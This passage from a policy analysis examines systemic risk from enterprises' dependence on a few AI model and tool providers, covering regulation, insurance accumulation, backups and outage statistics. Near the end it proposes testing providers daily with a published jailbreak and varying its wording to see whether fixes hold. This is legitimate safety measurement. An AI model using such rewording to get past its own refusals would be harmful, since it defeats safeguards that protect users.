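| Supervision by financial regulators | None yet for specialist model developers in Britain or the EU |

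Money would also help AI customers less than it helps a clearing house's members. A default fund can pay a debt, but it can't match the wholesaler's invoices while the model is down. The closest equivalent to a default fund would be spare computing capacity that rival providers had promised in advance. According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86% of enterprise spending on model APIs. If a regulator required enough capacity to survive the loss of the two largest providers, and work was distributed in proportion to spending, the others would have to carry about seven times their normal load. Such a standard is impractical unless the market becomes much less concentrated.

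### What the authorities have said

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole British financial system, first assessed AI in detail in April 2025. It identified dependence on a few suppliers of models and computing infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026). In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the committee considers cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability than before, and links AI agents and open-weight models to deeper interconnections through common technologies and providers.

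In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, listed dependence on outside suppliers among the main AI-related vulnerabilities. In October 2025 it suggested that authorities track how critical an AI supplier's service is, how concentrated supply is, and how easily a firm could replace the supplier.

In December 2025 an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, by Stephen Cecchetti, Robin Lumsdaine, Tuomas Peltonen and Antonio Sánchez Serrano. The paper treats concentration among suppliers and similarity among models as separate dangers. It proposes "skin in the game" rules that would make AI providers and users bear a suitable share of the losses they cause. Clearing houses put their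 own capital at risk on the same principle. The rules would address the problem that a provider's customers bear most of the harm when it fails. The proposal is advice from academics and staff, not EU policy.

Survey data explain some of the concern. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), two British regulators, found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that financial firms considered most important in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of these systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Most relied on assurances and contracts from the supplier.

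*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of Financial Times coverage, reports that three suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships in a survey of about 100 firms. It also reports that 80% of the firms had deployed agents, but only 2% had given them much autonomy. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three suppliers had 73% of cloud relationships but only 44% of model relationships. The 44% figure is far below the three largest model providers' share of spending. It counts relationships rather than spending, and includes older kinds of AI that banks buy from many specialists.

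Outside suppliers caused about a third of the failures in the EU's first annual report on technology incidents at financial companies, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) puts the share at one in five for cyber incidents at euro-area banks. Neither figure by itself is evidence against concentration, because a bank that replaced one big supplier with ten small ones would still depend on suppliers, and perhaps on worse ones.

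### Which suppliers do regulators oversee?

European financial regulators can supervise a technology supplier directly under two sets of rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. The rules of Britain's critical third parties regime took effect the same month, but they bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it.

| | EU, under DORA | UK, critical third parties |
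|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated | 19, in November 2025 | Four in July 2026 and five in November 2026 |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock |
| Regulators' powers | Demand information, inspect, recommend changes, impose fines in some cases | Demand information, assess resilience, make and enforce rules |
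| Anthropic or OpenAI designated by early December 2026 | No | No |

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that EU regulators start from registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts. They then consider how much the financial system relies on a supplier and whether its customers could find an alternative. The British government named its first four critical third parties in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, and Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) lists the other five.

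No specialist model developer is on either list, but three designated companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, offer Claude and other models through their clouds, and Google also trains Gemini. It is unclear how closely regulators will look at those models. British oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and the announcement describes the four companies as cloud and technology providers without mentioning models. A regulator might therefore test whether Amazon's cloud can survive a power cut without checking whether a model hosted there has started to misread invoices.

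At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, EU officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for DORA oversight in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Marc Andries, who helps to run that oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but nobody gave a timetable. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the government in January to designate critical AI and cloud providers. The committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms later, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

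Designation doesn't make a hub smaller or give its customers an alternative, but it can make failures rarer and recovery faster if regulators find weaknesses that customers can't see. EU regulators may struggle to do this with American companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators have over cloud providers, even where the list includes EU subsidiaries. Regulators would face the same difficulty with Anthropic and OpenAI.

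Banks and insurers stay responsible for their own suppliers under both regimes. British rules require a financial firm to decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate and stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. Shelby argues that firms usually express the limit as a length of time, which suits an outage but doesn't cover an integrity failure. Shelby proposes that firms also set a limit for wrong answers and treat the service as failed once it exceeds that limit.

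### How an insurer sees a shared provider

An insurer can pay for many unrelated fires in a year, but not for one fire that burns down every house it covers. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use agents, and each has a 5% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $50 million and will rarely pay more than about $70 million. Now suppose that 550 of the companies use the same model provider, and a fault at that provider causes each of them to claim $1 million. The insurer would then owe $550 million at once, about 11 times a normal year's claims.

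In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues describe six sources of accumulation risk. The table's right-hand column covers whether a backup model provider would reduce the loss.

| Source | Would a backup model provider help? |
|---|---|
| A fault, bad update or withdrawal at a model provider | Yes, if the customer notices and can switch |
| An outage at a big cloud company | Only if the backup runs on a different cloud |
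| A flaw in a widely used application or tool | No |
| A weakness shared by all agents, such as a flaw in MCP | No |
| A court ruling that makes many companies liable | No |
| Harmful interactions among large numbers of agents | Perhaps, if the agents then behave less alike |

Trout and colleagues say that insurers currently control these risks bluntly, by excluding certain losses, such as those from large outages at model providers, and by limiting most cover to tens of millions of dollars. But the researchers estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that don't mention AI. An insurer may therefore have far more customers who rely on one provider than it realises.

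Concentration also makes some of an insurer's work easier. Trout and colleagues hope that insurers will eventually get data on customers' AI use directly from cloud and model providers, which is simpler to arrange with three companies than with 300. They also count fast patching as an advantage, since developers rebuild much of the technology every few months and a hidden flaw has less time to lead to claims. But they say that model providers haven't yet matched the big cloud companies' record on reliability.

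One proposal for covering the largest losses is a mutual insurer owned by the model developers, partly modelled on arrangements in the nuclear industry. It would be the closest equivalent to a clearing house's default fund. But three companies receive 95% of enterprise spending on model APIs, so a mutual would have few large members to share the cost, and a fault in software that all three use could hit them all at once.

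The authors have commercial interests in how people see these risks. Trout and three co-authors work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance and certification for AI agents. Others work for insurers, including QBE and Generali, or for the broker Aon. All of these companies could profit if customers see AI risk as serious but insurable. One author works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, and both companies benefit if customers believe a provider's failure would do limited damage. The report says that not every author endorses every claim in it.

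### How many firms have a working backup?

Trout and colleagues expect the damage from a provider's failure to be limited by its several model families and by the hot backups that they say most application developers keep with other providers. OpenAI's shared-login outages make the first safeguard less reassuring. In the example above, the $550 million loss would fall to $55 million if nine in ten affected companies could switch before suffering any damage, and to $275 million if half could.

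The claim about backups has no cited source, and no survey has tested it directly. The best available figures are on how many companies use more than one provider. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of financial companies used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. Since the first two figures add up to 133%, at least 33% of the companies must have used both OpenAI and Google. By the same reasoning, at least 11% used both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is nearly a third of Anthropic's users. The true overlaps could be much larger.

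Ramp's data on American businesses of all kinds show a smaller overlap, with 16% paying both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both sets of figures describe companies that buy AI, whereas the claim is about developers who build applications. The figures show that many companies have the contracts they would need for a backup, but not that most have a working one. Cursor, for example, had several providers and still went down on 3 September 2026.

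Shelby sets a stricter test, which also applies to human backups: a fallback doesn't count if a company has written it down but not staffed or practised it. Shelby gives the example of a bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. If the bank deletes the rules, it can't return to them, even if its continuity plan lists them as a fallback. An AI customer-service agent is less of a problem while the call centre has enough trained staff to take over, but the agent's success gives the company a reason to cut those staff.

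Insurers don't appear to rely on backups either. Trout and colleagues consider losses from the failure of an upstream model provider uninsurable at present, and advise insurers to exclude them. Backups wouldn't entirely remove the need for this exclusion, because they don't protect against wrong answers that nobody has noticed. But if insurers could verify that most customers would switch to a backup within minutes, they would have much less reason to exclude ordinary outages.

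## What evidence could decide between the two sides?

The ideal test would compare total harm over, say, ten years in the present ecosystem with total harm in one where the same agents did the same work using more providers. Nobody can know either total in advance, so the test would have to compare how likely each ecosystem is to exceed each possible amount of harm.

If one ecosystem is less likely than the other to exceed any given amount of loss, it is better whether people care more about everyday losses or about disasters. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. If each is less likely to exceed some amounts, the answer depends on which losses matter most. Both sides were right about the earlier example, because relying on a single provider left fewer agents down on average but made it more likely that all 1,000 would stop at once.

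Anyone making the comparison also has to specify who the extra providers would be. Five new companies as well funded as Anthropic, each with its own data centres, would be very different from five small firms serving the same open-weight model from one cloud. Training a competitive model is so expensive that a less concentrated model market might still have only six or eight big providers. But a single developer can publish an MCP server, so a less concentrated tool market could have thousands of providers.

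### Why the existing record misleads

Only one of the two ecosystems exists, and simple comparisons within it are unreliable. For example, large providers have often been the fastest growing, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and growth. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's outages and incidents rose along with its monthly visits. The cause could be size, or it could be rapid growth, in which case failures would become rarer when growth slows. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow each provider over several years, including periods when it was large but no longer growing quickly.

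Customers also differ in ways that affect the results. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared code changes that developers made with two Claude models. Developers merged changes made with Opus 4.8 into their projects 2.6 percentage points more often than those made with Fable 5, which had scored higher on coding tests. Among changes by the same developer in the same project, the gap was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

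The same problem affects comparisons of companies with and without a backup provider. Suppose companies with a backup lose two hours of work in an outage and the others lose six. If the first group is better prepared in general and would have lost only three hours without the backup, then the backup accounts for only one hour of the four-hour difference.

### What three quiet years prove

Suppose there has been no catastrophic failure in 36 months. If the chance of one in any month is *p*, the chance of 36 quiet months is (1 − *p*)³⁶. This is 5% when *p* is about 8%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the quiet record is compatible with any monthly rate up to about 8%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. It is known as the rule of three:

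upper limit = 3/*n*

Here *n* is the number of months, and 3/36 is 8.3% a month, or about one catastrophe a year. The true rate could be far lower, but showing that it was below one a decade would take 360 months (30 years) without a catastrophe, and the ecosystem would have to stay much the same throughout.

With so little data, people's conclusions depend heavily on what they believed beforehand. Suppose one analyst starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one catastrophe in 12 months, and another with a belief equivalent to having seen one in 120 months. After both observe 36 months without a catastrophe, the first expects one every four years and the second expects one every 13.

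The rule is also easy to misuse in comparisons. If ten small providers have each had 36 quiet months, adding their upper limits gives a limit of about 80% a month for the group. But if they fail independently and at the same underlying rate, pooling their records gives 360 quiet months. The limit is then 0.83% a month for each provider and 8.3% for the group, the same as for one large provider with 36 quiet months. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits produces an even more pessimistic estimate and can make comparisons incoherent.

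Researchers could settle the dispute sooner by studying smaller, more frequent events than by waiting for catastrophes. These events include joint outages, switches between providers and security fixes.

### Do rival model providers fail together?

The data for a first study of joint outages are already public. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) presents an archive of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers from January 2025 to October 2026. The archive combines status pages, engineers' reports and other sources, and merges duplicates, such as the 35 hourly tickets that the Chinese provider Moonshot opened for a single outage.

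Over about 16,000 hours, the archive has 887 hours of disruption at OpenAI and 838 at Anthropic, counting only problems that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day. If each company's own incidents didn't overlap, the two companies' disruptions would coincide for roughly the following times:

| Correlation between the two companies' disruptions | Hours disrupted together |
|---|---|
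| 0 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 128 |
| 0.3 | 291 |

Anyone can download the archive and count the actual overlap. A total near 47 hours would support spreading work over more providers, because it would mean their failures are nearly independent. A total near 291 hours would mean extra providers offer much less protection. Since Chu and colleagues found strong weekly patterns in both companies' failures, researchers should also shift one company's record by whole weeks and measure the remaining overlap. Overlap that disappears after the shift probably has a common cause.

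The archive is less useful for finding that cause, because 95% of the providers' status reports don't give one. Among the disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud supplier. Researchers could use the map by Cen and colleagues to identify suppliers to investigate. For example, it shows that OpenAI serves its models through Google Cloud. But about 80% of the map's ties come from a single document, and it leaves out private contracts.

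Status pages also make it hard to tell how bad an outage was. OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as about 0.3 of a minute, so its API's 7,891 minutes of outages up to August 2024 were counted as 3,340. A university could get better data by sending the same small request to every large provider once a minute and publishing the results, but only the providers know how many customers each failure affected.

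### What happens when customers lose a model?

The 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a natural experiment because a government order determined who lost the model and when. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Most of the first group moved to Opus 4.8 during the withdrawal. The share of the first group's changes merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 available, a difference that could be chance. They opened about five changes a day both before and during the withdrawal.

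This is modest evidence that an older model from the same provider can be an adequate backup, but it doesn't show what happens when a whole provider fails. Hua also left out the first weekend after the order, when a badly prepared switch would do the most harm, because changes opened that weekend might contain code written earlier. In a sample of the changes, developers had merged 95% of their own, so a merge is weak evidence of quality.

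Researchers could learn more by studying the next outage that stops a whole provider for several hours. They could group companies by the backup each had tested beforehand (none, another model from the same provider, or a second provider) and compare how far each group's hourly completed work fell below normal. The hub argument would be much weaker if most companies had a second provider and kept working, and much stronger if most stopped anyway. Customers and gateway companies have the necessary logs. A gateway with thousands of customers could publish how many switched and how quickly, without naming them.

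Researchers should also measure how much work a failure destroys and how much it only delays. Wu studied automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain, where new trading programs and trades are public. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing new programs fell by about a third. It seemed to rebound on the third day after, but the total for the four days was still about 15% below normal. Trading by programs already in use showed no clear drop in the types that are easiest to measure. So these disruptions mostly interrupted the writing of new software, and some of that work was finished later. The blockchain doesn't show which traders switched to another AI provider.

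### Testing backups on purpose

Companies can also test failover without waiting for an outage. A company could block its agent's access to the main provider at random hours, starting with 1% of tasks, and record how many tasks were lost, repeated or done wrongly. It could also check for the five gateway faults in *FailureAtlas*. By the rule of three, 60 successful exercises in a row would put the failure rate below about 5%, as long as the exercises were realistic and the system didn't change.

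Companies that volunteer to test switching AI providers are probably the best prepared, so a regulator would learn more by choosing companies at random. One company's test can't show whether, if a provider failed, the others could take on all its customers' work at once. That would require a joint exercise in which many customers switch in stages and the providers report how much spare capacity they have left.

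An exercise tests the staff more than the software when a tool has no substitute. Without the wholesaler's delivery records, for example, staff have to check deliveries by phone.

### Simulating a different mix of models

Researchers can simulate an ecosystem that doesn't exist, but their assumptions may determine the result. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* calculates that a fleet of 256 agents needs $782 of capital per agent to cover its losses in 99% of cases if the agents share a model, and $153 if they fail independently. A fleet spread over three or ten real providers would probably need an amount between these two extremes.

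The theory in the trading study by Ross and colleagues suggests how much a mix of models could help. It divides the behaviour that doesn't correct prices into a part shared by agents from one model family, a part shared by all agents, and individual noise. In a large population the noise averages out. If the families' own parts are independent of one another, the variance that remains is

variance shared by all + HHI × variance shared within a family

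If the two variances are equal, lowering the HHI from 0.41 (the current level, measured by enterprise spending) to 0.10 reduces the total variance by 22%. If the variance shared by all agents is nine times as large as the other, the reduction is only 3%. In the simulated market, most of the shared variance came from giving every agent the same starting cash and shares. A simulation could therefore make diversity look useless by putting all agents in identical circumstances, or make it look more effective than it is by assuming that rival models are independent.

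Researchers should vary the providers, the agents' circumstances and the shared faults separately, and count the errors that occur when work moves between models. They should also test the models to measure how similar they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of providers may overstate a system's real diversity, and that audits should compare how models behave and check the result against actual failures. One such test could be systemic adversarial robustness, which measures how many attacks it takes to defeat a group of models.

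### Comparing large and small tool providers

Tool providers are easier to study because both arrangements already exist. Large hosts run many MCP servers, while thousands of developers run their own. The next time someone finds a serious flaw in a library that both groups use, researchers could scan the servers daily and plot the share in each group that is still vulnerable. To allow for some developers being more careful than others, they could compare the hosted and self-run servers of developers who have both.

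If large hosts fixed nearly all their servers within two days while others took weeks, that would support the view that concentration makes the ecosystem more resilient. If large hosts were slow, or attackers usually struck before even a quick fix, the evidence would point towards fragility. Package registries and Internet scans provide some of the data, but many servers require a login, so the hosts would have to release their own update records.

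The nearest equivalent for hosted models is to send each provider the same published jailbreak every day and record when it stops working. Researchers could do this without access to the providers' internal systems, but they would need to vary the wording, because a provider might block only the published version.

### Pooling incidents and insurance claims

Insurers and regulators could measure how harm grows with the number of companies that fail together. They would need to know each incident's time, provider, cause and cost, and whether the affected company had a backup. If the average loss per company stays the same as more companies are affected, total harm is proportional to the number affected. If the average loss rises by more than about 23% each time that number doubles, ten small providers cause less expected harm than one large provider that fails half as often as each of them.

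All the records need to label causes in the same way. Ranganathan and colleagues wrote a rulebook for labelling Microsoft's incidents, and people who applied it agreed closely (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Insurers could adapt it, but many exclude losses from outages at model providers, so their claims data would leave out some of the most relevant events. The pool should therefore also include incidents that no policy covered.

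The table lists results that would support each side.

| Observation | Concentration makes the ecosystem fragile | Large providers make it resilient | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models:** joint outages at rivals | About as common as chance predicts | Much more common than chance predicts | Public |
| **Models:** response to a whole provider's failure | Most customers stop | Most customers switch within minutes | Customers and gateways |
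| **Models:** joint failover exercises | Backups fail or the other providers run out of capacity | Nearly all work continues | Nobody yet |
| **Models:** simulations with more providers | The worst losses fall sharply | Losses barely fall, or handover errors cancel the gain | Researchers could produce it |
| **Tools:** speed of security fixes | Large hosts are slow, or attackers strike first | Large hosts fix flaws long before small operators | Partly public, the rest with hosts |
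| **Tools:** possible substitutes | Other companies could do the job, but most agents use one | Only one company has the data, so extra providers add no backup | Partly public |
| **Both:** average loss as more companies fail together | Rises steeply | Stays about the same | Insurers and regulators |

Existing disclosure rules would make only part of this evidence public. EU financial companies must report major technology incidents to their supervisors and keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors could combine the two to see which companies a supplier's failure had hit at the same time, but the public gets only summaries. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but not most outages and wrong payments. Britain's reporting rules for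 critical suppliers don't yet apply to specialist model developers. Regulators could still publish how many companies each shared failure affected and their median loss, without identifying any of them.
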